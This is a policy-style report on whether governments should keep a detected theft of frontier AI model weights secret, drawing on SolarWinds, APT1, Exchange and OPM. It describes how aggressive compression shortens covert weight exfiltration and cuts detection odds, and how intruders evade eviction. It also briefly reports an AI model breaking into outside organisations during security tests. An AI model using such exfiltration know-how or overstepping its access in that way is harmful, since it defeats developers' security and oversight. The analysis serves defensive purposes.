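# Counterintelligence reasons for keeping a detected AI model weight theft secret

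## How weights are stolen and how a theft comes to be noticed

Counterintelligence is the work of finding out what foreign spies are doing and then blocking or exploiting it. Spies may now want a frontier AI model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time. The most direct way to get one is to copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A government that discovers such a theft can announce it, tell a few parties in confidence, or tell nobody. There are three counterintelligence reasons for keeping quiet. A thief who learns of the discovery will react to it, an announcement can expose the person or the intercept that revealed the theft, and a thief who suspects nothing can be deceived.

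Intelligence services have long weighed the reasons for keeping a theft secret when documents are stolen or networks are hacked, but very little writing applies those reasons to AI models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on whether the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a highly capable American model. It is one of the few early treatments of the government's side of the problem. Most claims about secrecy after a weight theft are therefore inferences from other kinds of theft, and they need some care because a model is an unusual thing to steal.

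### What a thief gets, and what he still needs

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on protecting them because they hold the result of costly computing power, data and improvements in training method. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids these costs. In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley compared the loss to the theft of a finished product rather than a blueprint. Banks's office published the letter as *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

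To run the stolen file, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it, software that feeds text through it, the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect) and engineers who can put these together. RAND judged these hurdles to be low, because many employees know the architecture, a thief may be able to infer it from the weights, and running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, called such needs "fairly small potatoes" in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The cost is low for one user, but a state that wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of people, or to run thousands of copies as software agents, would need a great many AI chips, so the same theft is presumably worth more to a thief who already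 has them.

Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a developer publishes a model's weights, a hosting site can later remove the file, but anyone who saved it keeps it. A stolen file on a foreign ministry's servers is even harder to remove. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and use it without the developer's monitoring. Raising the alarm will not recover the weights, so keeping the theft secret gives up less than it would if a scientist had been kidnapped or centrifuges stolen. But the thief can start using the model at once against people who do not know that he has it.

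Weight theft is often confused with distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. The distiller uses the original model as a customer, and the resulting model is usually much weaker. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that distillation is far from the only threat to American companies' intellectual property, and she listed network intrusions and insiders separately. Most public accusations concern distillation. For example, a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. An accuser in a distillation case can often rely on the company's own customer records, and revealing their contents does little harm to an intelligence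 service.

Weights can also get out through an accidental leak. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leaked model is public on the internet, so a government cannot usefully hide the leak. The question of whether to keep a theft secret arises when someone takes the weights and keeps them private.

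### Why the copying takes time

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. RAND regarded this as an advantage for the defender, since a file that large is hard to move unnoticed. A company that sells access to a model must keep it online, but the data centre's outbound connection only needs enough capacity to send customers their answers, which are small because they are text. With so little capacity, an intruder who has reached the weights must send them out slowly, hidden among ordinary traffic.

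How slowly is the subject of Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. In simplified form, their model of the theft is

T = cM / r

where T is the number of days the copying takes, M the size of the weights, c the fraction of that size left after compression, and r the amount of data the thief can hide in outgoing traffic each day. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, about 3.6 terabytes, and set p at 0.1%. Suppose that the uncompressed file would take a year to get out. The defender then has about a 31% chance of noticing in time. Shrink the file to one thirty-second of its size, the ratio they used in their estimates, and the copying takes between eleven and twelve days, with a chance of detection of about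 1%.

Companies already compress models for everyday use, by a factor of up to about four with little loss, but those models have to stay usable. A thief can accept a file that works badly at first and repair it with a modest amount of extra training. In experiments, Brown and colleagues reached 16-fold compression this way and suggest that 100-fold is possible, which would cut a theft from months to days. The 16-fold result comes from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6 points on a standard knowledge test. A model of 7 billion parameters, compressed about tenfold and repaired with much less training, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 on the same test. The evidence for larger factors is weaker, because it comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights of bigger models matched the originals, without full tests of how those models then performed.

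The model also assumes that the daily chance of detection is the same however active the thief is. It ignores the computing that compression requires on the victim's machines, which a defender might notice. It excludes an insider who carries the weights out on a drive, for whom bandwidth does not matter.

A theft over the network takes time, so a defender may notice it partway through. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, in which case cutting the connection at that point prevents most of the loss. It also tips off the thief, who learns from an announcement or a visible countermeasure that he has been detected. Once the whole model has been copied, cutting the connection can no longer save it. If compression keeps improving, thefts will take less time and more of them will be discovered too late.

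### Four ways of noticing

A theft is most likely to show up first in the developer's own network monitoring, if the developer is looking. A server that only answers users has a narrow range of normal behaviour, as Brown and colleagues note, so unusual traffic should stand out. But the server's workload varies so widely that an intruder may be able to hide in the variation. When monitoring does catch a theft, the first to know is the developer or a contractor it pays to watch the network.

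Such monitoring has a mixed record. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, intruders hid a backdoor in a software update and installed malware in more than 200 chosen organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo attributes the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service and cites an estimate that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. AI companies can also miss things in their own logs. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had broken into outside organisations during security tests as far back as April. Anthropic found out only in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to audit those tests. Nobody stole weights in that episode, but the evidence went unexamined for about three months.

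Insiders leave other traces, such as file access that does not fit the job, an undeclared second employer, or unexplained money or travel. Nevo calculates that if a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each of them, the chance that none of them leaks is only a little over a third. The firm holds the access records, so it will usually notice suspicious access first, but a security service may detect the insider earlier if it was already watching the foreign recruiter. Grassley and Banks cite the 2026 conviction of a former Google employee for stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. That was an insider case, but by their account he did not take model weights.

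Sometimes the victim sees no sign of the theft, and a state discovers it by spying on the thief. The state may intercept a message reporting that the model has arrived, or have an agent in the laboratory that received it. The firm may never be able to find out on its own, since, as Bengio and colleagues observe, AI developers have no access to the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, want governments to share more of it with developers. Of the four ways a theft is noticed, this is the one in which a state could keep the theft secret even from its victim, and in which an announcement would reveal the most about how the state found out.

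Lastly, the thief may use the model where others can see it. The model's answers alone are weak evidence of theft, because a model distilled from the original would also resemble it. A better test is a forensic watermark, a faint pattern that the developer adds to the weights. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit message recording when and where a copy was made, and could still read it without error after further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Reading the mark requires the suspect weights, so the developer can do it if the thief publishes them; otherwise an intelligence service would probably have to obtain a copy. The first to learn of the theft may therefore be the developer, an intelligence service or even an outside researcher, who has no reason to keep it secret. An outside researcher would not recognize a stolen model that the public has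 never seen. In August, Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) published questions about how well companies protect such undisclosed models from theft.

Whichever of the firm and the government learns of a theft first can decide how to handle it. If the firm finds the theft and doesn't report it, the government cannot plan a response, and if the firm has already announced it, the government cannot keep it secret. Grassley and Banks asked each of the nine companies for its policy on notifying the US government when it suspected that a foreign-linked actor had copied its weights, or for an explanation if it had no such policy.

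### Degrees of disclosure

A state that learned of the theft first has several options between telling nobody and announcing it publicly, roughly as follows.

1. The victim firm. Until it knows, it cannot close the hole. Every employee who learns of the theft is also another way for the thief to hear of it, above all if the thief has an insider there.
2. Other developers, whom the same group may be attacking. They need to know what to look for more than whose model has gone.
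3. Allied governments, which may hold other pieces of the evidence and have companies of their own to protect.
4. The suspected state, in private. Diplomats can then protest or threaten without a public quarrel, but the thief now knows.
5. The public, without the name of a culprit.
6. Public attribution, which means saying openly who did it.

Selective disclosure means telling some of the first three groups on the list while keeping the matter from the public and the thief. A government need not inform them in order, and it can give some audiences more detail than others. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models has a public text with the accusation and a classified annex for cleared readers. A firm that learned first has a different list, with its own government at the top. Informal channels among companies also matter. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues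 consulted ranked sharing information and incidents across laboratories, industry and government as their second most important AI security priority, behind only a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of weight theft as of December 2025, although they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Alper put it a little more loosely in a 2026 Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, writing that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights. The article covers letters in which Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five companies for data on all known attempts to access their weights illegally,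 so he apparently did not already have such a list.

Capable states could probably steal a model's weights. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and sets out five security levels, each meant to stop one class. The classes differ widely in ability. In one example RAND (2024) gave when it released the study, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's software, while the strongest state has more than an 80% chance. For level 3, which covers organised cybercrime and insiders, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to twelve months. Only levels 4 and 5 are meant to hold against serious state operations, and RAND said in 2024 that some of the measures needed against the strongest states were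 not yet feasible.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters, in a story carried by the Daily Sabah, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said it could not verify the claim. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying that neither is fully at level 3. Anthropic's August risk report had already described its protections as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods, though the company believed that no leading developer had yet done better.

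The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is hard to interpret. Let q be the chance that a theft, had one happened, would be public knowledge by now. An empty record then multiplies the odds that a theft has happened by 1 − q. If q were 0.9, the empty record would cut the odds tenfold, and if q were 0.1, it would cut them by only a tenth. There is reason to think q is not high. Intruders can go unnoticed for a year or more, and Nevo remarks of the SolarWinds hack that governments' losses often stay classified, while private companies tend to play down the damage. Embarrassment, markets and rivalry all give people motives for silence, but this report covers the counterintelligence motives. A government that acted on those would lower q further, and outsiders would see the same empty record whether it had hidden several thefts or had none to hide.

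## What a thief does when he learns he has been detected

A thief who learns he has been detected can make the loss worse, and preventing that is the first counterintelligence reason for silence. Six reactions seem likely, based on evidence from other kinds of network espionage. How much each one matters depends on whether he has finished copying the weights.

### Six likely reactions

A thief who learns he has been detected has little left to hide, so he may stop sending the weights out slowly and rush to finish. In the earlier example, where 3.6 terabytes take a year to copy, he sends just under 10 gigabytes a day. If a warning reaches him halfway and he then sends a hundred times as much each day, he will finish copying the remaining 1.8 terabytes in less than two days, provided the connection can carry that much. Keeping the detection secret prevents this only while the copying is still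 running, and it matters most near the end, when he needs only a little more time to complete the file.

An intruder usually has more than one way into a network, so he may also abandon the route the defenders have found and switch to one they have not. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a talk for the security company Mandiant, described attackers who replaced all their tools and servers within two days. Others moved to the victim's own remote-access system when defenders blocked their first route, or shifted their working hours to match the victim's so that they could counter the clean-up as it happened. This reaction still matters after the weights have been stolen, because the same access could give the thief the next model, or the research and code that explain how to build one. Keeping the detection secret gives the defenders time to close all his routes before he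 reacts.

A thief who learns he has been detected can quickly destroy evidence. Logs can show which model was stolen, how it was taken, and whether the thief got all of it, and a government needs this information to judge the threat. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), in an advisory written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, tells responders to collect logs and other data before acting against the intruder, and to avoid tipping him off when they act. Once investigators have copied the records, secrecy is no longer needed to protect the evidence on the victim's systems. Some thieves also remove traces without any warning that they have been detected. An investigator interviewed in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* said the code from the SolarWinds operation contained no trace of its makers.

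A thief can easily copy the weights to more places, and a careful one will probably make backups whether or not he knows he has been detected. Secrecy therefore does little to prevent copying, except while the weights are in transit. Stolen data often passes through a rented server on its way to the thief. The SolarWinds intruders used such servers for most of their communications, often with addresses in the victim's own country, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If stolen weights were on a server like that, a court order might secure the only copy, unless a warning led the thief to move it first. That opportunity probably lasts hours or days, and it ends when the file reaches a machine in the thief's own country.

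A thief may also start using the model sooner. He might have been holding back because a sudden jump in his abilities would raise suspicion, a reason that disappears once he is exposed. But exposure could also make him more cautious, since open use would confirm the accusation. A thief who stole the model to use it and doesn't know he was detected has no reason to leave it idle, so secrecy can probably delay use only if he was already postponing it for fear of discovery.

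Finally, he will try to learn how the defenders found out. If his own traffic gave him away, he will correct his methods, and the next theft will be harder to detect. If the discovery came from an agent or an intercept, his search will endanger that source, which is a separate reason for secrecy. Secrecy protects against both for as long as it lasts, whether or not the copying has finished.

### Why responders map the intrusion before they remove it

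Incident responders, the people who clean up hacked networks, have a rule to learn the full extent of an intrusion before evicting the intruder. Eviction means removing his access, ideally all at once. The reason for the rule, according to Aldridge's paper on removing targeted intruders, is that such an adversary may analyse and react to each step responders take, and will keep coming back whatever they do.

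If an intruder has five routes into a network and the responders have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 59% chance of finding all five. If they close four, the intruder sees four routes fail within an hour, realizes he has been detected, and uses the fifth to watch the clean-up and build new ones. If more searching raises the chance of finding each route to 98%, the chance of finding all five rises to about 90%. That searching takes time and only works if the intruder doesn't know about it. These figures are invented, but they show why a few days of silence can help a great deal at this stage.

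CISA (2021) set out an eviction procedure for agencies affected by the SolarWinds operation. The agency first works out which systems trust one another, which accounts the intruder could have used and where his known methods have left traces. If it cannot show that all activity on the relevant accounts was harmless, it should assume that he has the highest level of access. It then disconnects the network from the internet for three to five days and completes a fixed series of steps in order. For example, it twice resets the password of the account used to sign the network's login tickets, because the system still accepts tickets signed with the previous password. After that it removes the malware, rebuilds machines and changes passwords and keys. CISA warned that completing only some of the steps would leave agencies exposed to long-term, undetected intrusion.

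Evicting an intruder is hard. When CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software for planning evictions, an agency official told MeriTalk that organisations had struggled for years to find the right steps and sequence. Delay is also risky. In its 2012 incident-handling guide, the American standards institute NIST told responders to identify every affected machine, but cautioned that an intruder they knowingly leave in place may extend his access or attack others from the same network.

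That danger is greater when the intruder is copying weights. In ordinary espionage, a victim who watches for one more day loses one more day's worth of documents, but if the thief is about to finish copying a model, watching for another day can mean losing nearly everything. A company in that position may have to block the route to the weights first and deal with the rest of the intrusion later. It could make the block look like an ordinary fault, although a thief whose transfer has just stopped would have reason to suspect he had been detected.

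### SolarWinds, 2020

The SolarWinds operation is the best-documented case of the problem. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the process SolarWinds used to build its updates. They tested a harmless change in October 2019 and then added a backdoor, which up to 18,000 customers downloaded between March and June 2020. The intruders followed up in only a small fraction of those networks. Counts differ, but the company's chief executive told NPR it was about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies.

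FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, found the intruders in late November 2020. An alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. A colleague called the employee, who had not registered it. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told two House committees that more than 100 employees then worked on the case almost around the clock (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). The company called in the FBI, and on 8 December it announced that an attacker, probably a state, had broken in and taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences.

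At that point the investigators still did not know how the intruder had got in. They had exhausted almost every other lead when they took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December and published how to detect the backdoor the next day. Reporters already had the story, and Mandia told NPR that he thought he had about a day before it came out. So FireEye announced a flaw that affected thousands of networks very soon after finding it, and the press determined the timing as much as anyone did.

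FireEye's announcement on 8 December revealed to the intruder that he had been caught, but other victims could not look for the Orion backdoor until the second announcement on the 13th. FireEye spoke early so that everyone could defend against the stolen tools, and it released more than 500 countermeasures. In late February Mandia reported no sign that any attacker had used the tools, so exposure did not lead to a burst of visible misuse. The countermeasures may have made the tools worthless, or the thief may never have meant to use them.

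Nobody has published a full account of what the intruder did in the five days between the announcements. CISA told agencies to assume a serious compromise if the backdoor's traffic had stopped abruptly before 14 December and their own defenders had not caused this. The intruder may have closed those channels after a warning, but he may equally have finished with them months earlier.

FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy then used a feature of the backdoor to switch it off everywhere. This did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered, and CISA expected infections that had moved to other channels to continue. In those networks, the intruders learned from the public clean-up that defenders were looking for them while they still had a way in. Waiting would not have prevented this, because 18,000 organisations cannot prepare an eviction in secret, though a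 handful of AI developers perhaps could.

It is harder to keep a detection secret from an intruder who can read the victim's email. CISA, which was itself breached, had seen adversaries target the accounts of IT and incident-response staff. It told organisations to discuss their response over separate channels and plan who could know what. A lawyer who advised SolarWinds told NPR that in earlier cases he had known intruders to read emails and listen to calls about how to remove them. A company that plans its clean-up on the hacked network has probably already tipped off the thief, even if it has said nothing publicly.

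The investigation also took longer than a weight theft might. FireEye, which had some of the best investigators in the business, needed about two weeks to find out how the intruder had got in. Brown and colleagues estimated that copying heavily compressed weights would take eleven to twelve days. A company that found such a thief on his first day, but waited to act until it understood the whole intrusion, could lose the model.

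#### The early sightings

Others saw signs of the operation before FireEye did. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) relays Wired's report that the US Justice Department noticed odd traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department asked Mandiant to investigate and also brought in Microsoft. SolarWinds' engineers searched their code and found no vulnerability. By July the investigators and SolarWinds had stopped talking, and in August the department bought Orion. Also in July, the security company Volexity traced suspicious activity at a client to what looked like a bad Orion update. It cleaned up the client's network but told neither SolarWinds nor the government because it thought its evidence was too thin. About three months later, the security company Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor and worked on the problem with SolarWinds,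 but they could not explain it and closed the case.

These parties kept quiet because they did not understand what they had found, not to avoid warning a spy. Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020* makes the same point about the department. The effect still resembled that of a secret, because each party held evidence that the others lacked, and the operation ran for about six more months. Even FireEye, which owned Mandiant, did not connect its own evidence, and it found the backdoor in December only after the same intruders had broken into its network.

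The harm from the lack of a warning is hard to measure. By the end of May many customers had already downloaded the tainted software, though SolarWinds shipped another tainted update in June. A warning could have prevented some of the later break-ins, in which the intruders chose particular victims and went further into their networks, but no public count shows how many of those came after May. It is also unclear what anyone could usefully have announced, because the company's own engineers had looked and found nothing. IEEE Cipher's *Items from security-related news* (2023) calls the episode a chance to stop the campaign, but that would have required somebody to combine the reports. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), its chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the country would still have been unaware of the hack if FireEye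 had not come forward, which no law required it to do.

In early January 2021 the American government formally said that Russia was "likely" responsible, which The Record noted the press had been reporting for weeks. On 15 April it attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and announced sanctions. The SVR had known since December that the Americans had found the operation, so the four-month wait could not have kept it unaware. Governments may delay attribution to gather evidence, prepare a response or protect a source, but once the thief knows he has been found, his reactions inside the victim's network are no longer a good reason to wait.

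### APT1 after exposure

The SolarWinds discovery is documented in detail, but there is little measurement of how the intruder's behaviour changed afterwards. On 18 February 2013, Mandiant published a report on a Chinese group it called APT1, and then tried to measure how the group changed. The report linked the group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army and described thefts from 141 organisations. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with it, such as internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that defenders could search for.

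Essner's slides report that the next day the group took its internet domains out of use and changed their registration details. It also removed backdoors and tools from victims' machines, cleared the folders where it had been collecting stolen files, and planted new backdoors. This is the best evidence that exposure prompts two of the reactions described above: destroying evidence and switching to hidden access. The timing makes coincidence unlikely, and these are practical steps a warned intruder would take.

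The slower effects are less certain. Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets* reported that APT1 was barely active for a few months after its exposure. By May 2013, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant*, the group was working at about 70% of its earlier capacity, with new servers and slightly altered versions of the same malware. For its annual report, Mandiant counted the sessions in which the hackers sent commands to machines they controlled, and compared 2013 with the previous three years. It concluded that the 2013 pattern suggested the group had acknowledged its exposure, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014).

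There are other explanations for the lull. It followed the Chinese New Year, when activity normally drops. Comparing the period with earlier years helps account for the holiday, however, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that activity returned to normal later than it should have. Mandiant also counted only the connections it could see, so activity would seem to fall if the hackers moved to servers that nobody had identified. Two months after the report, researchers at another company, Cyber Squared, told SecurityWeek that the group had not changed its tactics at all.

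Mandiant's own accounts also conflict. Essner claims in the slides that all the suspected Chinese groups reacted together, and takes this as a sign of central control. But in the 2013 statement covered in CRN's *Mandiant*, the company had said the other groups were not directly affected. So there is only weak evidence that exposing one group changes how others behave.

APT1 changed only what Mandiant had published. The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014) notes that the group left the rest of its infrastructure alone, and Essner adds that indicators Mandiant had not released stayed the same. A government could in principle announce part of what it knows about a weight theft and keep watching the thief using what it kept secret. This would be risky against a more careful thief, who might replace everything after a partial announcement.

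Defenders disagreed about whether the report was worth publishing. An IBM blog post on its first anniversary pointed out that disclosure makes an adversary abandon his servers, after which defenders may lose sight of him for a time. Dark Reading's *One Year Later* argued that the benefit to everyone who received the indicators far outweighed the harm to the few investigations that may have suffered. The case for publishing everything is weaker for stolen weights, because the indicators help only the few companies that hold such models, and a government can share them with those companies privately.

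Exposure did not stop the spying either. Essner reported that a year later all the groups had resumed normal activity, with the same targets and methods. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* (2016) found an overall decline in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups, but it began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year after the 2013 APT1 report. By then China was reorganising its military, and the United States had turned to indictments. The APT1 report may have contributed to the decline, but the data cannot separate its effect from those of the reorganisation and the indictments.

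### The rush before the Exchange patch

The closest parallel to a thief using what he stole sooner is the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Attackers had been quietly exploiting four previously unknown flaws since about January. In the last days before Microsoft released emergency fixes on 2 March, selective break-ins turned into large-scale exploitation, and several groups were using the flaws.

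The sudden rush looks like thieves hurrying because they knew their time was short, but the timing would look the same if the flaws had spread to more groups. Microsoft had given some security partners advance notice, and it investigated whether one of them had leaked the details. Other groups might also have found or bought the flaws independently. If a leak from the partners did cause the rush, then telling a limited circle can set off the reaction that secrecy is meant to prevent.

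The parallel applies only while the thief is still copying the weights. A patch makes a secret flaw useless on every server that installs it, so an attacker who expects one has good reason to hurry. Such a thief has the same reason, because eviction will end his chance to finish. Once he has the full file, it works just as well after the owner discovers and announces the theft.

### How long this reason lasts

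The risk that the thief will rush to copy the weights ends when the defenders have closed every route to them, which may take hours or days. They can copy the logs in about the same time. Mapping his hidden access takes longer, perhaps several weeks if he is skilled, and until that is done there is a good case for telling only the people who need to act. If he may also be inside other developers' systems, the case lasts until they have checked, since evicting him from one company would warn him at the rest.

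Evicting the thief ends most of this. If the network goes offline for days and comes back with every password changed, he will know that someone has found him. A later announcement reveals little about his access, because he no longer has any. It may still reveal that the victim knows the weights are gone, or that the government knows who he is. Those facts can be worth hiding, but the reason is to protect a source or a deception.

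A thief will probably try again whether or not he learns he has been detected. Essner reported that 38% of the companies attacked in 2012 remained targets after a successful clean-up. Continued secrecy would not discourage a second attempt, and it would leave other developers less prepared for attempts to steal their weights.

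## Watching the thief instead of stopping him

Defenders who keep a detection secret while they prepare to evict the thief want him gone within days or weeks. An intelligence service may prefer to leave him alone for months, because his activity reveals things that nobody can learn after he leaves. When he installs new tools, other companies can search their networks for them. The server he uses to control one victim's machines often controls machines at other victims. If he has a helper inside the company, he will probably contact that person eventually. The files he looks for suggest what he was sent to get.

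The most useful discoveries about a stolen model come after it has been copied, when a government would want to learn where the copy is, which chips it runs on and what the thief does with it. Knowing how many chips the thief has would help the government tell whether he can only experiment with the model or can use it throughout his state. The 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill about 19 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so a thief with a thousand such chips could run about fifty copies at once, or several times as many if he compressed them.

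Defenders can't see any of this from the victim's network, where the trail ends at the first outside machine that receives the file. They would need access to the thief's computers, or an agent close to the thief. Four cases from other fields, two involving stolen secrets and two involving extortion, show what watchers gained and lost.

### The OPM breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles human resources for the US federal government. In 2014 it also held the background investigation files of people who had applied for security clearances. The fullest public account of how they were stolen is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican majority staff.

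On 20 March 2014 a response team at the Department of Homeland Security told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) that data was leaving its network. It left between ten at night and ten in the morning, according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. OPM watched the intruder for two months instead of evicting him, with help from the FBI, the National Security Agency and others, to gather counterintelligence. In those months the intruder, whom the House Oversight Committee calls Hacker X1, copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. According to the committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), a witness who had worked on the response told the committee that these documents would help anyone who wanted the files, since they showed how the systems fitted together and might have contained account and machine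 names.

OPM then saw X1 install keystroke-logging software on several database administrators' workstations. It decided that he was getting too close to the background files and planned to evict him over a three-day weekend in May, in an operation it called the "Big Bang". Staff reset the administrators' accounts, replaced the user accounts he had compromised, and took affected systems offline. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, told investigators. By then Wagner was more worried about leaving the intruder in too long.

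The eviction on 27 May removed X1 but missed a second intruder, X2. He had logged in on 7 May with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed a backdoor. He copied the background investigation files in July and August. In December he took 4.2 million personnel records from a data centre at the Department of the Interior, and in late March 2015 he started copying the fingerprints. OPM found the first sign of him on 15 April 2015, when a contractor noticed traffic to a web address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name.

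X2 stole records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The files recorded drug use, debts and visits to mental health professionals. The theft also put American spies at risk. The CIA did its own background checks, so its officers posing as diplomats were missing from OPM's files, and China could look for diplomats with no file. Krebs on Security (2016) recounts a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy for this reason.

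It is uncertain whether evicting X1 in March would have saved the files. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, thought OPM could have prevented the later thefts by securing its data and then pulling the plug, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected, Congressional Probe Concludes*. But X2 came in with a contractor's valid credentials, which an eviction aimed at X1 might not have touched. The committee dates the earliest activity linked to the theft of the background files to December 2013, three months before anyone was watching. It thought that requiring a second login step, which OPM did only in early 2015, would have cut off X2's access.

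The manuals are the loss that most clearly happened during the watch. The committee thought the two intruders were probably connected and possibly coordinated, because they had the same target and similar methods and timing. If so, the documents X1 took while OPM watched may have guided X2. OPM disagreed with much of the report, and Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, would not support it, partly because he thought it neglected the role of contractors. The objections CBS News reported were about blame and OPM's later improvements, not the sequence of events.

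In return, as far as the public record goes, OPM learned that X1 wanted the background files. It knew this by late May, and another intruder had taken the files by the end of August. American intelligence agencies may have learned more and kept it secret. But OPM logged so little of its network activity that the country will never know for certain everything the attackers took, according to a conclusion quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). A defender who cannot see the whole network may watch one thief and miss a more skilled one.

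#### What OPM told the public

OPM announced nothing while it was watching X1 from March to May 2014. In July, after press reports, it admitted that an intruder had taken material, but it did not say that the material concerned the background investigation systems, and it said he had taken no personal information. A second intruder, X2, was copying personal information that summer. Counterintelligence can explain the silence while OPM was watching, but it hardly explains the vague statement in July, because X1 already knew that OPM had thrown him out.

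OPM disclosed the thefts in stages in 2015. It told Congress about the theft of personnel records on 30 April and the public on 4 June. It told Congress about the theft of background files on 27 May and the public on 9 July. OPM did not finish sending the first round of letters to the 21.5 million people in the background files until December 2015, about sixteen months after X2 had copied them. The committee concluded that OPM had misled the public about the extent of the damage.

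#### The decision not to name China

American officials said privately that the evidence left little doubt that China was responsible, which China denied. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration still decided not to blame China publicly. Officials explained why, mostly anonymously, in a Washington Post article that SBS republished as *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*.

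U.S. officials' main counterintelligence reason for not publicly blaming China for the OPM data breach was that an accusation would need evidence, which could reveal how the United States spied on China. The White House was unwilling to describe even in broad terms how it knew who was responsible. One official said the benefit of publicly blaming China did not outweigh the likely loss in intelligence collection. *US Unlikely to Blame China Publicly Over OPM Data Breach*, a Reuters article published by NDTV, also reported a fear that a public dispute might lead foreign spies to tighten their security or collect more intelligence.

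The government also had reasons for silence that had little to do with protecting intelligence. Officials regarded the theft as ordinary espionage of a kind the United States also practises, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the NSA, said he would have done the same without hesitation. If America indicted Chinese spies, China might indict NSA staff. The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* also reported two diplomatic considerations, the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, in which China took part, and a visit by President Xi Jinping planned for September. Because the government had so many motives, the case is weak evidence that concern for sources alone would have kept it quiet.

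Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, criticized the decision, arguing that the lack of consequences would encourage more spying. Senator Susan Collins, another critic, thought that showing an adversary you know who he is could help deter him. The officials' partial answer was to impose sanctions without explaining them publicly and tell Beijing privately that OPM was part of the reason. That would have deterred China a little, but it would also have confirmed that the Americans knew.

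A government might find it harder to stay quiet about a weight theft. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies such as US Steel, because it treated the theft of commercial secrets as outside the accepted rules of spying. A frontier model is a commercial secret, but it may also be a military asset, and a government that sees it mainly as a military asset could decide that stealing it is within the rules of spying.

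### Kaseya: a key held back

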